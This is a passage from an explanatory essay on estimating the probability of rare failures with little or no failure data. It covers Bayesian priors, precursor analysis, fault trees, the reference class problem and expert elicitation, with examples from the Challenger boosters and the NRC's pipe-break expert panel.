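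Winkler and colleagues fitted a Beta(0.042, 27.96) prior to two judgments. It gives a posterior mean of 0.022%, with a 95% upper bound of 0.11%. When they hold the prior mean at 0.15% and vary the prior's weight from 1 to 5,000 imagined patients, the upper bound never exceeds 0.4%, far below the 1.8% from the rule of three.

That range doesn't make the informative answer robust, however, because over the same weights the estimated risk for the next patient runs from below 0.001% to 0.145%, a wider spread than among the defaults. The fitted prior also goes beyond the two judgments it was based on. It implies a 50% chance that the new agent's risk is below about 1 in 700 million, which nobody in the example claimed. This is why 167 patients cut the estimate to a seventh, even though an agent exactly as risky as the old one would have produced the same clean record 78% of the time. A candid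 analyst would have to check what the fitted prior implies at the low end as well as the high end.

Their other example concerns Casey, the newborn daughter of one of the authors, who tested positive in an experimental screening programme for certain genetic metabolic disorders. The programme had already tested about 13,000 babies, and all their results were correct negatives. The chance that Casey was ill depended on how often the test gave false positives, and it had not yet given any. Winkler and colleagues put the prevalence of the disorder at 1 in 250,000 and the test's chance of detecting it at 99.9%.

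The rule of three puts the false-positive rate at no more than 3 in 13,000. Using that bound as the rate, Winkler and colleagues report a probability of 0.018 that Casey had the disorder (their rounded inputs give 0.017). Using the observed rate of zero would have made the disorder certain. After consulting medical experts, they chose a Beta(1, 999) prior for the false-positive rate. Updating it with the 13,000 negatives gave Beta(1, 13,999), which has a mean of 1 in 14,000. With that mean as the rate, the probability that Casey had the disorder was 0.053, almost three times 0.018.

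So the cautious-looking bound made a serious illness seem less likely, because assuming a high false-positive rate is pessimistic about the test but optimistic about the baby's health. A deliberate error in an estimate can push the result of a later calculation in the opposite direction, so Winkler and colleagues want analysts to be candid about the inputs and to report the whole distribution.

The example is better evidence against using a bound as an estimate than against default priors. The uniform prior would have given a false-positive rate of 1 in 13,002 and a probability of 0.049, almost the same as the full analysis's results. But the choice of default matters, since the Jeffreys prior would have given a probability of 0.094.

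The best argument for default priors is that they are harder for people with a stake in the answer to manipulate or challenge. Atwood notes that people "with various agendas" will challenge a risk assessment, and calls an uninformative prior ideal for defensibility. An applicant who wants approval can skew an informative prior in ways outsiders can't easily detect, but Beta(½, ½) is the same for everyone. Semkow argues more philosophically that two observers with the same knowledge must assign the same probabilities.

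But Semkow also holds that uninformative priors are invalid when any further prior information is available. A physicist whose detector has registered no counts, which is the case Semkow studies, may well know nothing else about the source, but engineers always know something about a reactor protection system before its first test. A default prior also protects against manipulation only if someone fixes it before the test. An applicant who can choose between the uniform and the neutral prior afterwards can cut the estimated risk by two thirds without having to defend any engineering judgment.

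A regulator could fix one default prior as a public benchmark and let the applicant argue for a better one. Structured elicitation makes an informative prior harder to slant, and worst-case priors limit what an applicant can gain from the parts of a prior that nobody can justify. For the protection system, the benchmark would sometimes be enough. If the requirement is an expected failure probability of 1 in 1,000, all three usable priors in the table meet it after 1,000 demands without a failure, though the uniform prior only just does. None of them meets a requirement of 1 in 10,000. The confident engineer's estimate of 1 in 11,000 does, but only because the engineer's prior is equivalent to 10,000 imagined demands, and the regulator would need to ask what evidence supports them.

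## What evidence can stand in for the missing failures?

The confident engineer's prior carried as much weight as 10,000 demands, but nobody had run any of them. Support for it would have to come from similar systems that have failed, from less serious failures of the same system, or from its components, which fail often enough for their failures to be counted. *Zero failure data* (Atwood and Vaurio, 2014) discusses using similar equipment and breaking the system into parts as alternatives to pessimistic upper bounds.

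People tried all of these on the space shuttle's two solid rocket boosters. In January 1986 hot gas leaked through a joint in one booster, destroying the shuttle Challenger and killing its crew. Weeks earlier, a federal safety panel had put the chance of a booster failure at 1 in 1,000, while NASA used 1 in 100,000, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *NASA Estimate of Rocket Risk Disputed*.

### Similar systems

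Pumps of the same design in different power plants don't all have the same failure probability, because their age, maintenance and use differ. Empirical Bayes estimates how p varies across such a family and uses that spread as the prior for a new member. If p has a mean of m and a standard deviation of s across the family, the matching beta prior has

a + b = m(1 − m)/s² − 1

a = m(a + b)

Observed failure frequencies vary partly by luck, so the analyst has to subtract that part before calculating s.

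A new member's own record counts for more when the members of its family differ a lot. Suppose two families both have a mean p of 1%, but the standard deviation of p is 0.5% in the first and 2% in the second. The first family's prior is equivalent to 395 imagined demands, and the second's to only 24. After 100 demands without a failure, the estimated p is 0.80% for a new member of the first family and 0.19% for a new member of the second.

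Empirical Bayes treats m and s as known once it has estimated them. Hierarchical Bayes gives them a prior, so the new member's prior includes the uncertainty about the family. The difference matters most in small families. Five members may be enough to estimate the average roughly, but they provide little information about how much members vary.

Statisticians had a family of about that size when they estimated the risk of booster failure for the shuttle flight that launched the Galileo planetary mission in October 1989. They combined failure data from five military solid rocket programmes with the shuttle's own record before and after Challenger, and tried ordinary, empirical and hierarchical Bayesian methods. The point estimates agreed fairly closely, but the intervals differed substantially. They settled on a 1 in 60 chance of catastrophic booster failure, with a 90% interval from 1 in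 578 to 1 in 21. Both figures in dispute before the accident lie outside that interval.

The shuttle flew 105 missions from Galileo's launch to the end of the program in 2011, none with a catastrophic booster failure. The chance of such a record would have been 17% if the risk per flight were a constant 1 in 60, and 83% if it were 1 in 578. The estimate of 1 in 60 was probably too high, but these flights don't rule it out.

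*Performance of Empirical Bayes Estimation Techniques Used in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Gribok, Agarwal and Yadav, 2018) tested these methods on a larger scale. It estimated failure rates for five kinds of component at US nuclear plants from 1998–2000 records and compared them with what happened at each plant in 2001–2015. The best empirical Bayes methods sometimes had about half the average error of using each plant's own observed rate. Uninformative priors did worst. Giving every plant the industry average also did well, even though a statistical test had rejected the idea that all plants shared one rate.

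However, for motor-driven pumps, the method with the best results overall gave worse estimates than the plant's own record at 33 of 99 plants. Gribok and colleagues found that the loss of accuracy can be particularly severe at plants with unusually high failure rates. Safety analysts may be looking for pumps that fail often, but in the first family above, a pump that failed on 5 of 100 demands would get an estimate of only 1.8%, because the prior pulls the estimate towards the mean.

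### Precursors

A precursor is a lesser event that can lead to the severe failure. If the severe failure always begins with one, then

rate of severe failures = rate of precursors × chance that a precursor becomes severe

With several kinds of precursor, the analyst adds up the products. Regulators use cracks and leaks in reactor pipes in this way.

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, made a rough calculation of this kind for the shuttle's main engines in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He counted about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running. Thirteen of them came in the first half of that time, so he guessed that there would be at least one new surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. A mission uses each engine for about 500 seconds, so his guess implies a chance of a new surprise per mission of 1 in 500 for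 each engine, or about 3 in 500 for the shuttle's three engines.

Some of those surprises would affect only one engine, and the shuttle could abort with two engines. Feynman therefore puts the chance of losing a mission to an engine surprise at no less than 1 in 500. This implicitly assumes that at least a third of the surprises would be severe. The test record supports the rate of surprises, but the one-third share is a judgment.

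The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has collected precursors to core damage since 1979. For an event such as a loss of outside power, it calculates the chance that the event would have led to core damage, given what had already gone wrong. For equipment that was out of order for a time, it calculates how much the chance of core damage rose. The usual threshold for a precursor is 1 in a million. The *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) lists 74 precursors in the ten years to 2024. Two of them, both losses of outside power, each had at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to core damage, and together they made up about 65% of the total risk.

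These figures are enough for a minimum estimate:

two largest precursors ≥ 2 × 10⁻⁴

all 74 precursors ≥ 2 × 10⁻⁴/0.65 ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁴

The US fleet has 95 reactors, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. If the fleet's size was typical of the decade, the precursors occurred over about 950 reactor-years, and the estimated rate of core damage is at least 3 in 10 million per reactor-year.

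The number of precursors hardly affects this result. If the NRC had missed ten of the 72 smaller ones, adding them would raise the total by about 5%. If the two largest were each ten times more dangerous than the NRC calculated, the total would be almost seven times as high. Yet experience can hardly check how dangerous precursors are. None of the 74 damaged a core, so the rule of three puts an upper bound of about 4% on the average chance of core damage. Hunter's figures imply a minimum average of about 4 in a million, which is ten thousand times lower. Only the NRC's models of the plants can support a number that small, and those models depend on estimates for components and operators.

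The count also depends on definitions. In March 2024, a transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana had a calculated 6 in a million chance of leading to core damage. It did not qualify as a precursor because the threshold for such events varies by plant, and Waterford's was 18 in a million. A loss of outside power at South Texas that July did qualify, at 4 in a million. Feynman writes that the US aviation regulator treated a cracked turbine blade as a failure, but the shuttle programme came to count only a completely fractured one. The programme's definition could hide a problem altogether, since no engine had failed under it.

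The shuttle programme also misread precursors it did record. Hot gas had eroded the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster joints, on several earlier flights, and officials treated the safe return of those flights as evidence that erosion was acceptable. On one flight the erosion had reached a third of the O-ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut one full radius deep, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the designers had not intended the rings to erode at all, and that nobody understood why the damage varied from flight to flight.

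A near miss can raise the estimated risk even though nothing terrible happened. Suppose that an analyst starts with a Beta(1, 9) prior for the chance of erosion on a flight, and another Beta(1, 9) prior for the chance that erosion destroys the shuttle. Both have a mean of 1 in 10, so the estimated risk per flight is 1%. A flight then has erosion but lands safely. The first mean rises to 2/11 and the second falls to 1/11:

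2/11 × 1/11 ≈ 1.7%

A flight with no erosion would have lowered the estimate to 0.9%. Recording both flights as successes loses this difference. But if the analyst had already known exactly how often erosion occurred, the near miss would have lowered the estimate, because it would have been evidence only about whether the shuttle could survive erosion.

Even that calculation assumes that erosion is equally dangerous on every flight. Statisticians later analysed 23 launches that preceded the accident and found strong evidence that temperature affected O-ring damage. Challenger took off at 31°F, colder than any of those launches, so the earlier near misses were a poor guide to how dangerous erosion would be that morning.

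### Component failures

A fault tree starts with the severe failure and works backwards through the combinations of component failures that could cause it. If any one of several component failures is enough, the analyst adds their probabilities, which is accurate when the probabilities are small. If several must happen together, the analyst multiplies their probabilities, provided the failures are independent.

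MIT OCW's *RPRA 5. Data Analysis*, a set of lecture slides, reproduces some component failure estimates from the 1975 Reactor Safety Study. A motor fails to start on between 1 and 10 in 10,000 demands, a relay fails on between 0.3 and 3 in 10,000, and a circuit breaker fails on between 3 and 30 in 10,000. A pump that needs one of each has a failure probability between 0.00043 and 0.0043. A system that has two such pumps and needs only one has a failure probability between 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ and 1.8 × 10⁻⁵. The tenfold uncertainty about the components becomes a hundredfold uncertainty about the system if the estimates for both pumps share the same error. Gribok and colleagues similarly warn that errors build up as a fault tree combines hundreds of thousands of components.

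Common causes can introduce much larger errors into the calculation. Suppose each pump fails on 1 in 1,000 demands, but 5% of those failures come from a cause that disables every pump at once, such as a flood or a faulty maintenance procedure.

| Number of pumps | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, with 5% from a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |
| 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
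| 3 | 10⁻⁹ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 4 | 10⁻¹² | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

With three pumps, ignoring the common cause makes the system look 50,000 times safer than it is. A fourth pump gives almost no further protection. Even if only one failure in 1,000 had a common cause, three pumps would fail together about once in a million demands, a thousand times as often as you would calculate by multiplying their individual failure probabilities.

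The booster joints had a backup with this weakness. Each joint had a secondary O-ring in case the first failed, but cold weather threatened both. O-rings seal poorly at low temperatures, and tests after the accident showed that water in the joint would have frozen and could have pushed the secondary ring out of place. Multiplying the two rings' separate failure probabilities would have left out this shared cause.

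An analyst who includes common causes in a fault tree still has to estimate how often they occur. Common-cause failures are rare at any one plant, so the estimate usually comes from pooling data across many plants, which raises the same problems as using data from similar systems. The calculated failure probability also doesn't account for causes missing from the tree, however likely they are.

A physical model, such as a load-strength model, can calculate the chance that the load on a part exceeds its strength. If both follow bell curves, with a mean strength of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and a mean load of 60 and a standard deviation of 5, the part fails on about 1 in 5,800 occasions. If the load's standard deviation is really 10, it fails on about 1 in 430. The result depends on rare heavy loads and unusually weak parts, which are the cases with the least data.

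NASA also had a model of O-ring erosion, which assumed that damage rose with the 0.58 power of the heat because that curve fitted data on a similar material. Feynman points out that some data points were twice as high as the curve, so erosion of twice the predicted depth would have been unsurprising even if the rest of the model was right.

### The reference class problem

All of these methods require deciding which cases are similar enough to count. For solid rockets, Feynman gives different failure rates for different groups. Of nearly 2,900 flights, 121 failed, or about 1 in 25. For mature designs, 1 in 50 might be more reasonable, and special care in selecting parts and inspecting them might bring the rate below 1 in 100. The shuttle's boosters belonged to the first group, solid rockets in general, and arguably to the other two as well.

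The safety panel based its estimate of 1 in 1,000 on the record of 1,903 solid-rocket launches. NASA's chief engineer rejected the comparison, telling Congress that it ignored better designs and the wider safety margins of crewed rockets. He said similar estimates for the Apollo missions had been "so pessimistic that we threw away the study". He had a reasonable case for using a narrower class, but NASA's figure of 1 in 100,000 was a design objective, and NASA had no class with a record that could support it. The shuttle had flown only 24 times before Challenger's last flight, all without losing a booster, and for that class the rule of three gives an upper bound on the risk of about 12% per flight.

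Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The same system belongs to many classes with different failure frequencies, and the data alone don't determine which frequency to use. Hans Reichenbach, a 20th-century philosopher of science, recommended the narrowest class with reliable statistics. His rule works when one class lies inside another, but classes can also overlap only partly. In a well-known example, nine of the ten Boy Scouts at a rodeo paid to get in, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian Boy Scout there. The chance that he paid is 90% or 67%, depending on the class, and the narrowest class contains only him, so it has no statistics to use.

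Wesley Salmon proposed using a reference class that no further relevant fact could divide. This defines the ideal class, but an analyst can rarely tell when they have found it. The definition is also awkward for software, because if a program always responds to the same input in the same way, the ideal class may be a single input, on which the program either always fails or never does.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that every theory of probability informative enough to guide action has its own version of the reference class problem, which some philosophers saw as a defect of theories that define probability as frequency. Part of his solution is to treat all probabilities as conditional. The boosters then have one failure probability given that they are solid rockets and another given that they are mature ones, and these don't contradict each other.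 But a launch director needs to know which one to act on, and Hájek accepts that treating probabilities as conditional leaves this open.

People who make many predictions can test rival reference classes on cases where the classes give different predictions. An insurer can do this with thousands of customers, but rare failures provide too few outcomes. If one class gives a booster failure rate of 1 in 50 and another gives 1 in 100, it would take about 300 firings without a failure to favour the lower rate by 20 to 1.

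Practitioners therefore tend to compromise. Some discount less relevant records, as Wilson and Fronczyk did when they counted 17 bomb tests as 7. Others use a hierarchical model that includes features such as a rocket's age and type, and estimate from the data how much each matters. The legal scholar Edward Cheng suggests comparing classes as statistical models, with a penalty for complexity. An analyst can also give each candidate rate a prior probability and update those probabilities on the system's own record. The table shows this calculation for the shuttle's boosters, with equal starting probabilities and two firings counted per flight.

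| Failure rate per booster | Before the first flight | After 24 flights without a failure | After Challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 25 (all solid rockets) | 25% | 7% | 29% |
| 1 in 50 (mature designs) | 25% | 18% | 39% |
| 1 in 100 (special care) | 25% | 29% | 32% |
| 1 in 100,000 (NASA's figure) | 25% | 47% | 0.05% |

The probability of NASA's figure nearly doubled over twenty-four successes, then fell almost to zero after a single failure. Before that failure, the estimated risk depended heavily on the starting probabilities. If they were equal, the estimate just before Challenger's last flight was about 1 in 110 per booster. An analyst who had started by giving NASA's figure 90% and dividing the rest equally would have estimated about 1 in 1,400.

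## How is expert judgment turned into a prior for an event nobody has seen?

When records are insufficient, as they were for the shuttle's boosters, analysts usually get their starting probabilities from experts. Elicitation can help experts state their beliefs precisely enough for others to check, though it can't supply knowledge the experts lack.

### From a question to a distribution

The facilitator first has to define the quantity, so that every expert answers the same question. "The chance that a pipe breaks" is too vague, because one expert may picture a pinhole leak in one weld and another the complete severing of any pipe in the plant. A usable definition specifies the size of the break, the equipment, the period and any causes to leave out, such as earthquakes. The facilitator then gives every expert the same evidence. Otherwise their answers may differ only because they have read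 different things.

Falconer and colleagues describe two direct ways to ask experts about p. The facilitator can name a value and ask how likely it is that p lies below it, or name a probability and ask for the matching value, called a percentile. Experts who find p too abstract can instead predict something observable, such as the number of failures in the next 1,000 demands, and the analyst then works backwards to a distribution for p, though this takes longer.

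Experts can also give probabilities indirectly. In the betting method that Falconer and colleagues describe, an expert chooses between a bet that wins A if the event happens and loses B if it doesn't, and the same bet with the sides reversed. Choosing the first implies a probability of at least B/(A + B). If A is £9,999 and B is £1, that means at least 1 in 10,000. In another method, the expert judges which of two cases is more likely to fail, and by how much. These comparisons produce only relative weights, so at least one absolute figure has to come from elsewhere.

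Next, the analyst fits a distribution to the answers. Suppose an expert on the reactor protection system thinks p is as likely to be above 1 in 10,000 as below it, and gives a 5% chance that it is above 1 in 1,000. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of p follows a bell curve, matches both answers, and so does a Beta(0.44, 1,770) distribution. Their means are close, at 2.7 and 2.5 in 10,000. But the lognormal's 5th percentile is 1 in 100,000, and the beta's is about twenty times lower. The expert gave no estimate for the low end, so this difference comes from the analyst's choice of distribution.

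The facilitator should show experts what their answers imply. The beta distribution implies an 82% chance of 1,000 demands without a failure. If that happened, the estimated p would fall from about 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 6,300. An expert who finds either figure absurd should change the original answers or ask for a different distribution. The last step is to record the final answers and the reasons for each.

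### Three ways to combine experts

Falconer and colleagues recommend using several experts, whose distributions must then be combined into one. The experts can agree on a distribution through discussion, or the analyst can combine their separate answers with a formula. Three well-known protocols differ in how they use these two methods.

In the Sheffield framework, experts first write down their judgments privately, then compare them and argue about the differences. The facilitator then asks them to agree on the distribution that a rational, impartial observer would hold after hearing the discussion, so nobody has to give up a personal opinion. If only one expert knows a good argument, the others can hear it and take it into account. However, a confident speaker may sway the group, and the result depends heavily on the facilitator.

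Roger Cooke's method weights experts by how they do on test questions whose answers the analyst knows. Experts state their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for each question. If a well-calibrated expert answers 20 questions, about one true value should fall below the 5th percentile, nine in each of the two middle ranges, and one above the 95th. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. An expert whose counts in the four ranges are 2, 8, 8 and 2 scores about 0.62, and one with 4, 6, 6 and 4 scores about 0.006. To set the weights, the method multiplies the calibration score by a score for how narrow the expert's ranges are, and it gives no weight to experts with very poor calibration.

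In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts answer alone, discuss the anonymised answers, and then answer again in private. The analyst averages the second answers, usually with equal weights. Discussion can clear up misunderstandings, and experts can revise their answers without backing down in public.

Cooke's method is the only one of the three that weights experts by how well they answer test questions, which is an advantage when they disagree widely. The test questions must have known answers, so they can't be about an event nobody has seen. An expert who answers them well may still be badly wrong about a frequency of one in a million years.

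### Why very small probabilities are hard to judge

People asked for a number tend to start from any figure they have recently heard and adjust it too little, a bias called anchoring. They are especially prone to it when estimating very small probabilities, because few people have a feel for the difference between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. Availability is the tendency to judge an event more likely if an example comes easily to mind. A recent disaster at another plant can therefore raise an estimate by more than it should.

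Experts also tend to give ranges that are too narrow. Falconer and colleagues cite studies in which as few as 65% of experts' 95% intervals contained the true value. Tregoning, Abramson and Scott (2008), in *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process*, describe a similar test on experts whom the NRC had brought together to estimate how often reactor pipes break. During training, 15 to 17 people, including some of the staff running the exercise, gave 90% intervals for facts about American men:

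| Question | Intervals containing the true value |
|---|---|
| Number of men aged 65 or over | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| Rates of six chronic conditions in those men | 55 of 90 (61%) |
| Ratios of those rates between men aged 45–64 and men aged 65 or over | 69 of 96 (72%) |
| Ratios between men under 45 and men aged 45–64 | 68 of 96 (71%) |

The group did better on the population questions than on the disease questions, although the population result is based on only 17 answers. If calibration can vary this much within one training session, test questions are an unreliable measure of how well experts judge pipe breaks.

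Feedback is the usual remedy for overconfidence. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, but an engineer who gives a pipe a one in a million chance of breaking each year will almost certainly never learn whether that was right. Falconer and colleagues describe statistical models that use past errors to correct an expert's new estimates, but these models need past estimates with known outcomes, which are missing for events nobody has seen.

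Recent forecasting research has the same limitation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 people who made forecasts in 2022 about dangers such as nuclear war, pandemics and artificial intelligence. Some were specialists and others were "superforecasters", people with proven forecasting records. On 38 questions resolved by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall. That is useful evidence about short-term forecasting, but little evidence about how well people estimate tiny probabilities. If all 38 questions had been about independent events to which a forecaster gave a 1 in 1,000 chance, the probability that none happened would be 96% if the forecasts were right and 68% if the true chance were ten times higher. Most forecasts of existential catastrophe by 2030 were very low, according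 to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, so checking them will take far more than one decade without a catastrophe.

The wording of a question can also greatly affect the answers. In a related survey, members of the public gave different answers when asked for odds instead of a probability. In a comment on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee of the institute wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, who either had settled views or were used to probabilities.

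Discussion does not necessarily bring experts closer to agreement, either. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tournament's specialists were more pessimistic than its superforecasters, especially about artificial intelligence. After four months of discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments, neither group had changed the other's views much.

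### The NRC's pipe-break panel

US reactors must be able to cope with the sudden, complete break of the largest pipe in their cooling system. Engineers widely regard such a break as extremely unlikely, and in the early 2000s the NRC wanted to know whether it could focus its rules on smaller, more probable breaks. It could not tell from operating records, because only small breaks had occurred. Models of crack growth were sensitive to small changes in their assumptions. The NRC therefore turned to experts.

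The NRC first rehearsed the exercise with its own staff. The answers suffered because nobody sat with the participants while they filled in the questionnaire, and many found it too difficult to make a single forecast covering 35 years. For the real exercise, the NRC started with 55 qualified people, approached 25 and chose 12. These 12 came from reactor vendors, a plant operator, consultancies, research laboratories and European regulators, and each had at least 25 years of relevant experience.

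The panel met for three days in February 2003 and defined six sizes of break, from a leak of more than 100 gallons a minute to one of more than 500,000. Its members were to estimate how often each would happen in an average plant after 25, 40 and 60 years of operation. They left out earthquakes, stuck valves and dropped cranes, and assumed that plants would keep operating much as before.

Some members of the panel first estimated frequencies for a few precisely described cases, such as a particular kind of cracking in a particular pipe. Every panelist, including those who made these estimates, then judged how much more or less likely a break would be elsewhere. None of the numerical questions required an absolute frequency. In one worked example, a panelist thinks one system's pipes are 100 times as likely as the reference pipe to cause the smallest leak, but only five times as likely to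 cause the second largest. For every ratio, panelists gave a middle value and lower and upper bounds, with a 5% chance of the truth lying beyond each bound. They also had to explain their reasoning.

Tregoning and colleagues argue that engineers know more about such comparisons than about absolute frequencies. The training results modestly support this, since the answers to the ratio questions were better than those to the question about disease rates. But asking for ratios can lead experts to anchor on the reference cases, a risk Tregoning and colleagues list. If a reference frequency is ten times too high, every estimate that relies on it will also be ten times too high.

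NRC staff and specialists then questioned each panelist individually for a day. The panelists revised their answers at home and could change them again after a joint meeting on the preliminary results. Each panelist gave separate estimates, which the staff combined with a formula. This process is closer to the IDEA protocol than to the other two.

The panelists largely agreed about what makes pipes break. They identified welds as weak spots, and most thought that a small pipe was more likely to break completely than a large one was to develop a hole of the same size. Their numerical estimates differed much more for the largest breaks than for the smallest. For the smallest break in a pressurised-water reactor, the highest and lowest medians differed by a factor of only 8, because steam generator tubes had ruptured often enough to provide data. For the largest break, they differed by about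 seven orders of magnitude. One panelist's 95th percentile was below everyone else's 5th, and another's median was above everyone else's 95th. Without those two panelists, the medians would still have differed by a factor of 100.

The staff also had to decide how far to correct for overconfidence. Treating every 90% interval as if it had only a 50% chance of containing the truth put three panelists' mean estimates above 1 in 100 per year for breaks of 3 inches or more in pressurised-water reactors. At that rate, US plants of this type should have had about 25 such breaks by the end of 2006, but they had had none. The staff chose to widen only the ranges that were narrower than the panel's average, which at most roughly doubled the mean estimates.

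### Which average?

The choice of average had a much larger effect. Suppose five experts put a failure probability at 10⁻³, 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁸. The arithmetic mean adds the estimates and divides by five:

(10⁻³ + 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁷ + 10⁻⁸)/5 ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁴

The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the fifth root, which amounts to averaging the exponents:

10^(−(3 + 5 + 6 + 7 + 8)/5) = 10^(−5.8) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻⁶

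The arithmetic mean is nearly 130 times the geometric mean. Almost all of the arithmetic mean comes from the most pessimistic expert, and without that person's estimate it would fall to about 3 × 10⁻⁶. The geometric mean's weakness is its sensitivity to very low estimates. If the most optimistic expert changed 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹², the geometric mean would fall to a sixth of its value, while the arithmetic mean would hardly move.

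The NRC's results show the same effect. These are the panel's mean frequencies per year for plants at the time, after the correction for overconfidence:

| Reactor type and minimum size of break | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boiling-water, ½ inch | 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.4 × 10⁻³ | 2 |
| Boiling-water, 7 inches | 7.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 36 |
| Boiling-water, 18 inches | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 |
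| Pressurised-water, ½ inch | 7.3 × 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻² | 1.4 |
| Pressurised-water, 7 inches | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 6 |
| Pressurised-water, 31 inches | 2.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 52 |

A 7-inch break in a boiling-water reactor is expected once in 137,000 years or once in 3,800 years, depending on how the panel's estimates are averaged. If a regulator set its cut-off at 1 in 100,000 per year, the choice of average would determine whether the break fell above or below it. Only the estimates for the smallest breaks can be checked against experience. Boiling-water reactors had had no such breaks in 1,023 reactor-years, from which the staff derived an estimate of 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ per year, close to the panel's 6.5 × 10⁻⁴. This agreement is reassuring, but it isn't independent confirmation, because many panelists had started from operating records.

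The staff used the geometric mean for their main results. They modelled each panelist's estimate as the true frequency multiplied by a random error that was as likely to be too high as too low. If this model is right, the errors tend to cancel when we average the logarithms. The staff objected to the arithmetic mean because, with answers this far apart, it reflects one or two people and "cannot be fairly described as a group estimate".

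That is a fair description of the panel's opinion, but a regulator needs the probability of a break, and the panel's central opinion may not be a good guide to it. Much of the 36-fold difference for 7-inch breaks comes from a single panelist, who thought that cracking in certain large pipes was nearly as likely to cause a big break as to cause a small leak. This looks more like a different theory of how those pipes fail than random error. If each panelist's theory has an equal chance of being right, the probability of a break is the arithmetic mean of their estimates, for the same reason that the chance of failure on the next demand is the mean of p. Using the geometric mean also assumes that the panelists share no bias, and a few questions about elderly men can't establish that they share none about pipe breaks. The NRC declined to recommend one set of estimates for every purpose, and its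 staff considered the full range of results when they proposed a new break size for the rules.

*Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) shows that even when experts are perfectly calibrated, the same set of forecasts can be consistent with many different combined probabilities. Suppose a failure normally has a 1 in 1,000 chance, and two calibrated experts each put it at 1%. If both are relying on the same warning sign, the combined probability is 1%. If they are relying on different signs, which are independent both when a failure is coming and when it isn't, the combined probability is about 9%. Any average of the two forecasts is 1% in both cases, so to combine them correctly the analyst has to know what evidence each expert used.

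Whenever possible, it is better to keep the experts' separate estimates than to reduce them to one number, because an analyst who has only the average cannot reweight the estimates when new data arrive. If the analyst gives each of the five estimates in the earlier example a probability of 20%, then 10,000 demands without a failure nearly rule out the estimate of 10⁻³, and the estimated p falls from 2 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.6 × 10⁻⁶.

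### Why the reasons matter later

If the reasons for an estimate aren't recorded, later reviewers can only accept or reject it as a whole. The NRC's panel based its estimates on what it knew by 2004. When the NRC reexamined them in 2025, it used the panel's written reasons as a guide to which estimates might be out of date.

The panel's estimate for small breaks in pressurised-water reactors, excluding steam generator tubes, was about five times what the operating record suggested. Tregoning and colleagues attribute the difference to concern about a kind of corrosion cracking in small components, which most panelists expected the industry to control within 15 years. If it did, the main reason for the higher estimate would be gone. If inspectors found the cracking in larger pipes, other estimates would need to change too. Evidence about whether the large pipes in boiling-water reactors leak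 before they break would bear directly on the one panelist's theory that dominated the arithmetic mean. The estimates also depend on the panel's stated assumptions. Tregoning and colleagues warn that significant increases in reactor power could change temperatures and flow rates enough to make past operating experience a poor guide.

The reasons are less helpful in deciding how far an estimate should move. These panelists gave broadly similar explanations but chose numbers that differed by factors of thousands, so an analyst who learns that a reason no longer holds can't work out the new number from that alone and has to go back to the experts.

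## How much probability should be kept for unforeseen causes of failure?

Experts can give reasons only for the causes of failure they have thought of. An analyst who gives every other cause a probability of zero can never correct that judgment by updating, because zero times any likelihood is zero. The statistician Dennis Lindley therefore recommended reserving probabilities of zero and one for statements that are logically false or logically true. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to "think it possible that you may be mistaken".

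An analyst who was certain of NASA's estimated failure rate of 1 in 100,000 for the shuttle's boosters would have been just as certain of it after Challenger. If the analyst had kept a probability of only 0.1% for a failure rate of 1 in 50, the accident would have raised that probability to 43%.

An analyst can allow for causes nobody has thought of by adding a catch-all hypothesis, "some cause not on our list". But updating requires the probability of the data under each hypothesis, and this one doesn't imply any particular failure rate. Suppose an engineer calculates from the listed causes that a reactor protection system has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing on each demand, and keeps a 5% probability for an unlisted cause. The system then handles 1,000 demands without failing. If an unlisted cause would raise the chance of failure to 1 in 100 per demand, the probability that one exists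 falls to about 2 in a million. If it would raise the chance only to 1 in 10,000, that probability is still 4.6%.

The engineer also needs a prior for how often an unlisted cause would produce failures. Past failures from unexpected causes are one guide, as in Feynman's estimate for the shuttle's engines.

### When the calculation itself may be wrong

A calculated risk is really the probability of a catastrophe if the argument behind the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that the argument may not be. If it is sound with probability s, then

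total risk = s × (risk if sound) + (1 − s) × (risk if flawed)

In their example, a report calculates a risk of 10⁻⁹. The argument looks solid, so they give it a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and they suppose that even then the catastrophe would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening:

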